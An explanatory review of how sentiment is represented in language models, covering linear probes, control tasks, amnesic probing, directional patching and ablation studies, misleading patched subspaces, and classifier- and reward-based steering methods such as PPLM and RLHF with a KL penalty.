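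A single direction may also not fully describe sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, varying the tone (formal or casual, for example) and the intended audience. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they measured the difference between the activations for each positive text and its negative partner, then looked for a direction common to these differences.

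The common direction was very stable. Average differences for held-out events had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.98 with it, where 1 means the same direction. Yet it accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical individual difference. The researchers could still predict a text's tone and audience from the remainder better than chance, so it was not all noise. A probe along the common direction can therefore classify well and still miss most of what changes in the model when a text changes from positive to negative.

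### Layer by layer in current models

In a transformer, researchers usually train one probe per layer and compare the results. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025), Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues did this for three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They tried twelve kinds of classifier and six ways of turning a text's token activations into one input. The simplest uses only the last token. Others average over all the tokens, or join the average to the highest and lowest values.

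On short film reviews from the Treebank, the best probes using only the last token reached 93.5, 95.2 and 95.3 per cent for the three models, from smallest to largest, at layers 8, 13 and 14. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers, but their results suggest that this depends on which tokens the probe uses. The best probe using all the tokens in the largest model reached 96.1 per cent at layer 3. The model may finish gathering information at the last token in the middle layers, while the sentiment of individual words is available much earlier. Each of these figures is the best of many combinations, so the small differences between them mean little.

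For six emotions, including anger and love, the best probe on the largest model used the first layer and reached 86.9 per cent. A model has barely begun to combine words at that point, so the probe was probably relying on which words the text contained. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Linear probes for sentiment reached 81 to 89 per cent accuracy at the first layer. In the two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose above 97 per cent in later layers.

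Accuracy at the first layer roughly shows how much a probe can achieve from words alone, and the gain in later layers is more likely to reflect context. As a more direct baseline, Bollepally and colleagues trained a classifier on weighted word counts alone. It identified 54.6 per cent of the emotions, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Using the model's activations raised accuracy by nine points.

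Khan and colleagues tested how much of this information lies along a few chosen directions. They trained some probes on only eight scores, one for each emotion direction, and others on random directions or on the full activations. They used two Qwen2.5 models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and activations of 896 numbers, the other with 3 billion parameters and activations of 2,048 numbers.

| Input to the probe | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B | Film reviews, 0.5B | Film reviews, 3B |
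|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight emotion directions | 88.66% | 90.70% | 81.88% | 79.13% |
| Random directions | 53.11% | 54.22% | 63.08% | 62.00% |
| Full activation | 91.70% | 93.46% | 89.11% | 91.28% |

With the emotion directions, the probe came within about three points of its score with the full activation on tweets, but fell 7 and 12 points short on film reviews. This may be because a critic can judge a film harshly without expressing sadness or anger. The directions also came from a different kind of text, online comments labelled by emotion.

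Khan and colleagues found that aligning a direction more closely with sentiment does not always improve a probe. They computed a valence direction by subtracting the average of the negative emotions from the average of the positive ones. In the smaller model, its cosine similarity with the sentiment direction for tweets was only 0.08. Removing a pattern common to neutral texts raised this to 0.72, but a probe on the eight cleaned-up directions scored 87.99 per cent, slightly less than before. Training sets the weight on each of the eight scores, so the original probe had already compensated for the poor alignment.

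Other work uses no sentiment labels. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) wrote about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then averaged the activations within each category. Radwan used the line along which the nine averages differed most as a valence direction, and evaluated it by AUC, the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. In Llama-3-8B, the AUC on Treebank sentences was 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on labels, which Radwan describes as 93 per cent of supervised performance. But the supervised probe looks weak, because the full-activation probe that Khan and colleagues trained on a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.959 on sentences from the same source.

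### Control tasks

A probe has its own parameters and learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed partly by its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels every word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A language model cannot have learned these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They then calculated

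selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang used activations from ELMo, a language model that preceded today's transformers. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules, reached 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, though Hewitt and Liang note that such probes can miss information that a model encodes in a more complicated way.

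The control task also changed how ELMo's two layers compared. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words. This could also explain the high accuracy of sentiment and emotion probes on the first layers of Llama.

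Sentiment needs a different control because its labels apply to whole texts. Random review labels would be uninformative, since no probe could do better than chance on new reviews. A closer equivalent would assign each word a random polarity and label each review by the sum of its words' polarities. If a probe predicted those labels almost as well as real sentiment, it might be doing little more than adding up word polarities.

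*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which assign labels at random, look nothing like natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper concludes that success on a control task may not come entirely from the probe, even when the labels are random.

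Researchers now also design controls to test specific alternative explanations for a probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUC, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

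### Information that the model does not use

A good result on a control task makes it more likely that the information is in the activations, but the model may still not use it. A network can compute something for one layer and not use it later, or a property can be detectable only because it correlates with something else the network represents.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* on BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always choosing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

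Removing information about parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7 per cent. BERT evidently used this information. A probe could also detect where phrases begin with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information changed BERT's accuracy only from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

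Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much BERT's output depended on the property. Six is a small sample for such a test, but the phrase example alone shows that a model can carry readable information that doesn't affect its output.

The gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses also appears within a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They used a separate network to split the model's activations into 16,384 simpler components, then ranked these by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 on each list shared only 12 components. Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the model's answers, compared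 with 6 per cent for 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1 per cent for 16 random ones.

Activations can also influence a model's answer when a linear probe can barely read the relevant concept from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of image models that count objects. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the same image positions, but those activations no longer affected the output. A researcher who intervenes wherever a probe is most accurate may therefore choose the wrong layer.

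The prompting results of Di Palma and colleagues hint at such a gap for sentiment. The best probe on their smallest Llama model classified 94.5 per cent of the Treebank reviews correctly. The model itself was right 72.1 per cent of the time when prompted directly for the sentiment, and no better than chance when prompted to reason step by step first. Its activations contained the information, but it often failed to turn that information into a correct answer. This may be partly because small models have difficulty following instructions, since the largest model answered 93.4 per cent correctly when prompted directly. It is similarly unclear how much the Qwen models use their emotion directions, since removing activation along them did only slightly more damage than equally large changes along random directions.

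## Changing sentiment inside the model: patching and ablating a single direction

Radford and colleagues overwrote their sentiment neuron but did not measure how much this changed the output. Tigges and colleagues looked for a single direction that represents sentiment in the residual stream of transformers, changed the activations along it, and measured how much the models' answers changed. They posted the work in 2023 and published a revised version with more models and datasets as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024).

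### The toy reviews

Every direction came from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", in which the adjective and the verb always agree in sentiment. The researchers used 55 adjectives to find directions and another 30 to test them. They kept the eight verbs, such as "loved" and "despised", for testing only. Some test adjectives are only loosely about quality, such as "modern" and "crisp", which count as positive, and "ancient" and "noisy", which count as negative.

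They scored the model's answer by subtracting the average logit of five negative continuations (terrible, awful, bad, horrible and disgusting) from the average logit of five positive ones (great, amazing, awesome, good and perfect). The task was the simplest sentiment task they could think of that small models could do without extra training.

A positive and a negative review from this template differ in only two words, so a direction that works on the template might represent only a short list of adjectives. The researchers therefore also tested their directions on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

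### Five ways to find a direction

In the table, *a* is the activation in the residual stream at the adjective, at one chosen layer.

| Method | Direction | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | average *a* over positive reviews − average *a* over negative reviews | Labels |
| 2-means | *c*₁ − *c*₀, where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the centres of two clusters | Activations only |
| Logistic regression | *w* / ‖*w*‖, where P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w · a*)) | Labels |
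| Principal component | the unit vector *d* along which *a · d* varies most | Activations only |
| Distributed alignment search | the unit vector *θ* along which patching changes the answer most | The model's output |

The 2-means method splits the activations into two clusters, assigning each activation to the cluster with the nearer centre. Neither this method nor the principal component method uses the labels. If they find sentiment anyway, it must be the main difference among the activations for these adjectives.

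Distributed alignment search patches activations along a trial direction between reviews of opposite sentiment and measures how far the logit difference moves towards its value for the review that supplied the patch. It then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to increase that movement. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the sentiment study, had introduced the method with other colleagues earlier in 2023. It is the only one of the five methods that optimises the effect on the output, and the researchers later used that same kind of effect to compare all five.

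In the smallest GPT-2 model, the directions at the first layer had these cosine similarities:

| | Search | 2-means | Regression | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-means | 0.73 | | | |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.79 | | |
| Mean difference | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.99 | |
| Principal component | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of the five methods' directions. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods had found noisy approximations of the same direction.

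In the published version, the agreement varies between models. Logistic regression and 2-means had a similarity of only 0.46 in Gemma-2B, and 2-means and the search only 0.30 in StableLM-3B. Even 0.30 is far above chance, but at that similarity the two directions still mostly differ. All these comparisons come from the first layer, so they show only that the methods roughly agree about adjectives, not that they agree about the sentiment of a text.

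### Patching along the direction

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole activation. Directional patching replaces only the part that lies along one direction *d*:

*a*(patched) = *a* − (*a · d*)*d* + (*a′ · d*)*d*

Here *a* comes from the review the model is reading and *a′* from a review of the opposite sentiment. Suppose *a* is (−1, 5), *a′* is (3, 1) and *d* is (1, 0). Then the patched activation is (3, 5), which takes its sentiment from the favourable review and everything else from the unfavourable one.

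The researchers measured the result in two ways. The first is the percentage of examples in which the logit difference changed sign, meaning that the opposite answer now had the higher logit. The second is how far the logit difference moved on average, with 100 per cent meaning a complete reversal. A move from 2 to −2 counts as 100 per cent, and a move from 2 to 0 counts as 50 per cent.

Tigges and colleagues reported these results for Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

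| Method | Toy reviews: answers flipped | Treebank: answers flipped | Toy reviews: movement | Treebank: movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100.0% | 53.5% | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% | 73.9% | 27.5% |
| 2-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 67.2% | 22.1% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% | 62.7% | 17.8% |
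| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

All five methods appear to work on the toy reviews, but on the Treebank the search flips just over half of the answers, while the other four flip between 12 and 17 per cent. A researcher who tested a new method only on the template could not have predicted this gap. Even so, it is impressive that a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives in one sentence pattern can reverse half of a model's judgements on phrases from real reviews.

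The test conditions favoured the method, because the researchers left out the Treebank phrases that the model classified wrongly and reported only each method's best layer. The toy percentages are all multiples of 1/22, which suggests that the toy test used 22 examples or a small multiple of 22. If so, a single review could account for the gap between 100 and 95.5 per cent.

Patching exchanges activations at matching positions in two texts, which probably put it at a disadvantage on the Treebank. In the template, the adjectives line up exactly, but in a pair of Treebank phrases, the word that carries the sentiment may come early in one and late in the other. The researchers formed 460 pairs with equal numbers of tokens to reduce this problem, but the important words can still fall at different positions. The drop from the toy reviews to the Treebank may therefore come partly from the patching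 procedure and partly from the directions.

### Sentiment stored at commas

The adjective and verb carry the sentiment of a toy review, so the model needs information from them to predict the last word. Transformers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones using components called attention heads. Tigges and colleagues identified nine heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that are mainly responsible for its predictions on the toy reviews. Several copy sentiment directly from the adjective and verb to the end. Others first copy it to the word "movie" in "This movie is", and further heads read it from there.

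The researchers patched the activations that this group of heads reads at the adjective and verb. Patching the full activations flipped 97 per cent of the answers and reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching only the part along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3 per cent and reduced the logit difference by 54.8 per cent. The direction therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what these heads use.

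The researchers used the term "summarization motif" for a model storing sentiment on otherwise neutral words, and found a clearer case of it in the toy stories about two characters invited to a gala. A typical story begins "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible." The model later has to predict whether Jack feels excited or nervous. In Pythia-2.8b, important attention heads read mainly from the comma after "parties", although a comma has no sentiment.

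To measure how much the commas matter, Tigges and colleagues fixed the attention pattern, which determines how strongly each head reads from each token. Without this step, the model could have read from other tokens instead. They then replaced the information that the heads copied from chosen tokens with information from a story in which Jack hates parties. Replacing it at every token lowered the logit difference by 75 per cent. Replacing it only at the phrases before the commas lowered the difference by 38 per cent, and replacing it only at the commas and full stops lowered it by 37 per cent, about half of the full effect.

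The full stops mattered more when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, for example about John's red hat, between the phrase and the question. With no added text, exchanging the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of exchanging the phrases before them. With 22 added tokens, the ratio rose to 1.15. Results also varied between models. In Mistral-7B, punctuation had a much larger effect than the phrases (100 against 16 per cent), while in Gemma-2B the phrases had the larger effect (68 against 42 per cent).

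### What ablation removes

Patching shows that a direction can change the answer. Ablation tests whether the model can still answer without it. Tigges and colleagues replaced the position of each activation along the direction with the average position in the dataset:

*a*(ablated) = *a* − (*a · d*)*d* + (average of *a · d*)*d*

Every text then has the same value along *d*, so the model cannot use *d* to tell them apart. Setting the value to zero would also remove the differences between texts, but zero might be far from the values the model normally computes along *d*.

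They ablated the direction found by distributed alignment search at every token and every layer of Pythia-2.8b on Treebank reviews. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. This could exaggerate the effect, because any disturbance could only lower accuracy, but ablating random directions changed it by less than one point.

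Ablating the sentiment direction lowered accuracy to 62 per cent. Guessing would get 50 per cent right, so the model had 50 points of accuracy above chance and lost 38 of them:

(100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 38 / 50 = 76%

Ablating the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 per cent, a loss of 18 points:

(100 − 82) / (100 − 50) = 18 / 50 = 36%

The abstract of the 2023 version gives the effect at commas as "nearly half" of the total, with 36 per cent in brackets, but the two figures have different denominators. Ablating the direction at commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, which is 36 per cent of the accuracy above chance and 47 per cent of the 38 points lost when the direction is ablated everywhere.

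The researchers also replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation. Accuracy fell by 19 points, only one more than when they removed the sentiment direction alone. For this task, nearly everything useful that the model stored at commas seems to lie along that one direction.

The published version repeats the ablation on 2,000 longer IMDB reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 57 per cent, so the model lost 86 per cent of its accuracy above chance. The effect was stronger than on the Treebank, even though the direction still came from the one-line template.

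These results also affect how researchers should test other methods. A tool that reads or changes activations only at words like "awful" can miss much of the sentiment information in a text. A researcher might then conclude that the model doesn't depend on sentiment, when it was using sentiment information from the punctuation.

### One direction or several

Tigges and colleagues raised several doubts about their claim, including whether sentiment is a single direction with two opposite ends. The model might instead have separate directions for positive and negative content, and subtracting averages would then give the difference between those directions.

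They reply that the two descriptions are equivalent. They found another direction that responds to emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If *x* is this direction and *y* is the sentiment direction, then *p* = *x* + *y* points towards positive content and *n* = *x* − *y* towards negative content. Given *p* and *n*, we can recover *x* = (*p* + *n*)/2 and *y* = (*p* − *n*)/2.

The algebra is right, but it means that a full description needs two numbers. Suppose a text contains an amount *P* of praise and an amount *N* of criticism. Its activation includes

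*P p* + *N n* = (*P* + *N*)*x* + (*P* − *N*)*y*

A review with three units each of positive and negative sentiment scores zero on *y*, as does a neutral text such as a train timetable. The sentiment direction alone therefore does not separate mixed texts from neutral ones, though *x* does.

It is also unclear whether the direction is universal or only the largest component shared by several directions that the model uses for different tasks. The researchers suspect that sentiment could be split into more specific features. To test this, they let distributed alignment search use two or three dimensions instead of one. If reviews needed more dimensions, the results on new data should have improved. In Pythia-1.4b they got worse, with Treebank flips falling from 53.5 per cent with one dimension to 49.0 with two and 39.4 with three.

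This shows that the extra dimensions learned from the template do not carry over to real reviews. Real reviews may still need more than one dimension, because a search trained on the template can't learn a direction that matters only for, say, irony or complaints about price. In the 2026 study by Du, Shi and colleagues, the common sentiment direction accounted for less than a third of a typical change, which gives some reason to expect that more than one is needed.

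The 2-means direction also worked less well on a different template, "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination. The traveller felt very". In the smallest GPT-2 model, clusters fitted to film adjectives classified held-out adjectives almost perfectly at most layers, but their accuracy on the adverbs never rose above 84 per cent and was below 61 at several layers. In a larger GPT-2 model, accuracy on the adverbs reached 95 per cent at the best layer. How general the direction looks therefore depends heavily on the model and the layer.

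The researchers also worried about overfitting. With small datasets and many possible settings and measures, they wrote, there is "a constant risk of gaming our own measures". Distributed alignment search is the most exposed because it trains on the same effect they used to evaluate it. They answered that the results also hold on the larger Treebank and in several families of models, and that simpler methods such as logistic regression serve as a check. The simpler methods do support the claim that a sentiment direction affects the output, but they offer less support for the size of the effect, since on the Treebank they flipped at most about a third as many answers as distributed alignment search. The ablation results all use the direction found by distributed alignment search.

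### When patching works on a direction the model does not use

A successful patch can be misleading even without overfitting. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output as intended although the model does not normally use that direction. The sentiment study, which Neel Nanda also supervised, cites an early version of this work.

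Their simplest example is a network that takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values and outputs *y*:

*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The output always equals the input, and only *h*₃ contributes to the output. The value *h*₁ holds a copy of the input but has no effect on the output. The value *h*₂ could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ and leaves out *h*₃. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the run on 1 and (5, 0, 5) for the run on 5. Their positions along *v* are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times *v*, which is (2, 2, 0). The patched values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

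The network answers as if it had received 5, even though *h*₃ never changed. The patch took the difference between the two inputs from *h*₁, where it has no effect, and used it to switch on *h*₂, which is normally inactive. A researcher who saw the network's answer would naturally but mistakenly conclude that *v* carries the input. Makelov and colleagues call *h*₁ a causally disconnected direction and *h*₂ a dormant one.

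Ablation has the same weakness. Removing the component of (1, 0, 1) along *v* leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), so the output becomes 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. This makes it look as if the network has lost its information about the input, but *h*₃ still contains it.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in the smallest GPT-2 model. They used sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying who John is giving something to. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary", which requires keeping track of which name came first. They ran distributed alignment search in two places.

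In one case, the researchers searched for a direction in the hidden part of an MLP layer, a component that processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 hidden numbers feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Patching along the direction they found reduced the logit difference between the two names by 46.7 per cent, whereas patching the entire layer slightly increased it. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in the dimensions with no later effect, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the original direction's effect was no evidence of what the layer had learned.

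The other search, in the residual stream, found a direction that reversed the model's preference in 74.8 per cent of cases. Removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads cannot read hardly weakened this effect. Everything the model computes at a token passes through the residual stream, so the real signal cannot bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching there and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

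Alternatively, the MLP layer might really contain two directions that carry the information and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule this out in any single case, but they find it implausible because, by their argument, such a pair would exist in almost every MLP layer that lies between two components passing a signal to each other.

The sentiment study does fairly well by these standards. Tigges and colleagues worked in the residual stream. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the learned direction was close to the difference between the averages for positive and negative adjectives, so the two groups do differ along it. They also looked at which components write to this direction, and found one neuron that responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another that responds to "but" after "not bad". These are plausible parts of a system for tracking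 sentiment, though the researchers call such examples anecdotal.

The researchers did not split the learned direction into connected and disconnected parts, so it is unclear why it did so much better on the Treebank than the simpler directions. It may represent sentiment more accurately, or it may partly work through routes that are normally inactive in the model. Its success on new data doesn't settle this, because Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction also worked when they tested it on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

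### Random directions of the right size

A comparison with random directions is only fair if both interventions change the activations by a similar amount. Texts usually differ very little along any one random direction, so removing it may barely change the activations, while removing the sentiment direction may change them a lot. Tigges and colleagues did not report the size of either change. The difference between the 38-point loss from removing the sentiment direction and the loss of less than one point from removing random directions could therefore be partly due to how much each intervention changed the activations.

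In a November 2026 study of two Qwen2.5 models, Khan and colleagues first completely removed the space spanned by their eight emotion directions at one layer. This space has seven dimensions because the eight vectors add up to zero. Accuracy on tweets fell by 9.33 points in the model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 9.67 points in the one with 3 billion. Removing seven random dimensions lowered accuracy by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

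The comparison is not decisive because the two removals changed the activations by different amounts. The researchers measured each change by its energy, meaning its squared length as a share of the activation's squared length. Removing the emotion space changed 4.66 and 8.10 per cent of the energy, while removing the random space changed only 0.77 and 0.35 per cent.

For each text, they then removed only a fraction *β* of the activation's part in the emotion space, choosing *β* so that the energy removed equalled that of a random removal. They repeated this with 50 random spaces. The excess loss is how much more accuracy the model lost when they removed emotion directions instead of random ones. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Treebank.

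| Model | Texts | Excess loss (points) | 95% interval | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Tweets | 2.39 | 1.21 to 3.67 | 0.002 |
| 3B | Tweets | 1.10 | 0.22 to 2.05 | 0.042 |
| 0.5B | SST-2 | 0.66 | −0.10 to 1.49 | 0.298 |
| 3B | SST-2 | 0.57 | 0.12 to 1.09 | 0.110 |

The correction accounts for the researchers' eight comparisons, any of which could have produced a significant result by chance. After it, both effects on tweets remain significant at the 0.05 threshold, but neither effect on film reviews does. The larger model's result on tweets is fragile because a stricter interval covering all eight comparisons includes zero. Khan and colleagues call the whole analysis exploratory, partly because they had already looked at the 600 tweets they used.

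Matching the energy makes the comparison fairer but the intervention much weaker. Energy grows with the square of *β*, so the average figures imply a typical *β* of about √(0.77/4.66) = 0.41 in the smaller model and √(0.35/8.10) = 0.21 in the larger one. The matched experiment therefore left more than half of the emotion component in place in the smaller model and nearly four fifths in the larger one, so one would expect small losses even if the model relies on these directions. The experiment shows that on tweets a change along the emotion directions does more harm than an equally large change in a random direction, but it does not measure how much accuracy depends on the emotion directions in total.

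### Why the large and small effects do not conflict

Tigges and colleagues found that ablating one direction removed 76 per cent of a model's accuracy above chance, while Khan and colleagues found excess losses of one or two points. The two experiments differ in almost every important respect.

Tigges and colleagues ablated a direction that they had trained to change sentiment answers, whereas Khan and colleagues ablated directions for emotions. On SST-2, the emotion space contained only 50 and 41 per cent of the squared length of a sentiment direction computed from labelled reviews, so even removing that space completely would have left half or more of the squared length intact.

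The interventions also covered different parts of the model. Tigges and colleagues removed their direction at every layer and every token, so the model could not restore it later or read it from another position. Khan and colleagues changed only one layer, and only at the tokens of the text. Attention heads in earlier layers might already have copied the sentiment to the tokens after the text, where the model produces its answer. The comma experiments show that models do move sentiment to neutral tokens in this way.

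The experiments also used different models and texts. Pythia-2.8b was trained only to predict the next word, while the Qwen models were trained further to follow instructions. The Pythia experiment started with reviews that the model had classified correctly, while the Qwen experiment included the model's mistakes. The 76 per cent figure is a total loss, with no control for the size of the change, whereas the 2.39 and 1.10 point figures are what remains after subtracting the effect of an equally large random change.

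A steering experiment by Khan and colleagues is closer to the earlier study because it includes a direction for sentiment itself. They added and subtracted vectors at the chosen layer, each 5 per cent of the activation's length, and measured on a logarithmic scale how far the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" moved. On film reviews, the sentiment direction moved the preference by 1.19 in the smaller model and 2.33 in the larger one, while the strongest of 50 random directions moved it by 0.22 and 0.47. A valence direction computed from the unprocessed emotion vectors did worse than the strongest random direction, but it did much better after the researchers removed a pattern common to neutral texts.

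A direction from labelled reviews has about five times the effect of the best random direction of equal size, which supports the claim that sentiment directions influence the output. This doesn't show how much these models normally depend on such a direction. Testing that would require ablating the sentiment direction itself, with controls of matching size, and neither group did this.

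## Steering with a trained classifier or reward

Researchers can also control a model's output by choosing a scorer, a program that rates text for some property, and changing the model until its text scores higher. They don't need to know where the model represents that property, whereas they had to find the sentiment neuron before they could overwrite it. Sentiment became a common test for scorer-based methods because accurate sentiment classifiers were easy to obtain.

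### Following a classifier's gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters without retraining it. They started from Bayes' rule:

P(text | positive) ∝ P(text) × P(positive | text)

GPT-2 gives the probability of the text, and a classifier gives the probability that the text is positive. The classifier is a linear probe with about a thousand parameters per attribute, trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank using GPT-2's activations averaged over the tokens.

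Attention heads read stored numbers, called keys and values, from the earlier tokens. Dathathri and colleagues changed these stored numbers, *H*, by adding an adjustment Δ*H* that starts at zero. Before each new token, they calculated the gradient *g* of log P(positive | *H* + Δ*H*), which gives the direction of change that raises the classifier's score fastest. They then updated the adjustment:

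Δ*H* ← Δ*H* + α *g* / ‖*g*‖^γ

Here α sets the step size and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects it. After 3 to 10 updates, GPT-2 computed new probabilities from the adjusted numbers and sampled the next token. This method is slow because it calculates a new push for every token, whereas a steering vector stays the same throughout a text. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) reported that a later version for chatbots took 148.5 seconds per token on one graphics processor.

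A gradient can also raise a classifier's score by producing nonsense that the classifier happens to like. Dathathri and colleagues added two safeguards. One was a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adjusted and original predictions, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The other combined the two predictions when sampling:

P(next token) ∝ P(adjusted)^0.9 × P(original)^0.1

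The exponent on the adjusted prediction was usually between 0.8 and 0.95. With an exponent of 0.9, a word whose probability the gradient had raised from 0.000001 to 0.1 would fall back to about 0.03, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

The researchers also generated several samples, discarded repetitive ones and kept the one their classifier scored highest. They tested the gradient and this selection step alone and together to separate their effects. They used 15 openings, such as "The potato", and asked for very positive or very negative text. Human annotators compared samples in pairs and could answer "both" or "neither". A separate classifier trained on IMDB reviews also scored the text.

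| Method | Right sentiment, people | Right sentiment, classifier | Fluency, people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Selection only | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 |
| Gradient only | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 |
| Gradient and selection | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 |

The full method works, but selection alone did about as well as the gradient alone and did not make the text less fluent. The original GPT-2 already wrote negative text fairly often, so a few samples were likely to include some. The gradient alone raised the human score for negative text only from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent, but raised the score for positive text from 3.7 to 41.5 per cent.

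For topics such as science and religion, the gradient alone raised the share of samples on the right topic from 11.1 to 46.9 per cent, while selection alone raised it only to 15.8 per cent. Someone who tested the method only on sentiment would have underestimated how much the gradient adds.

Perplexity, the automatic measure of disfluency, also did not reflect some of the damage. It measures how improbable a text is under another language model, and was 42.1 for the original model and 41.8 with the gradient alone, although the human fluency rating fell by three quarters of a point.

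### A reward whose best answer can be calculated

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) instead retrained the model's weights. They wanted to train language models on human judgements, and began with a "mock sentiment" task in which a classifier provided the judgements in place of people.

The model received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and continued it for 24 more. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored the result by the log odds that it was positive. The simulated person always chose the continuation with the highest score. From these choices, the researchers trained a reward model, a network that predicts how much the simulated person will like a text. They then trained the language model to produce text with a high predicted reward, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

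Training on the score alone would lead to incoherent text, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model:

*R* = *r* − β log(π / ρ)

Here *r* is the score of a continuation, π is its probability under the new model and ρ is its probability under the original one. The average of log(π / ρ) over the new model's continuations is the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Without the penalty, the model wrote lines like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

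Because the researchers knew the reward, they could also work out the best possible model for any given β:

π(best) ∝ ρ × exp(*r* / β)

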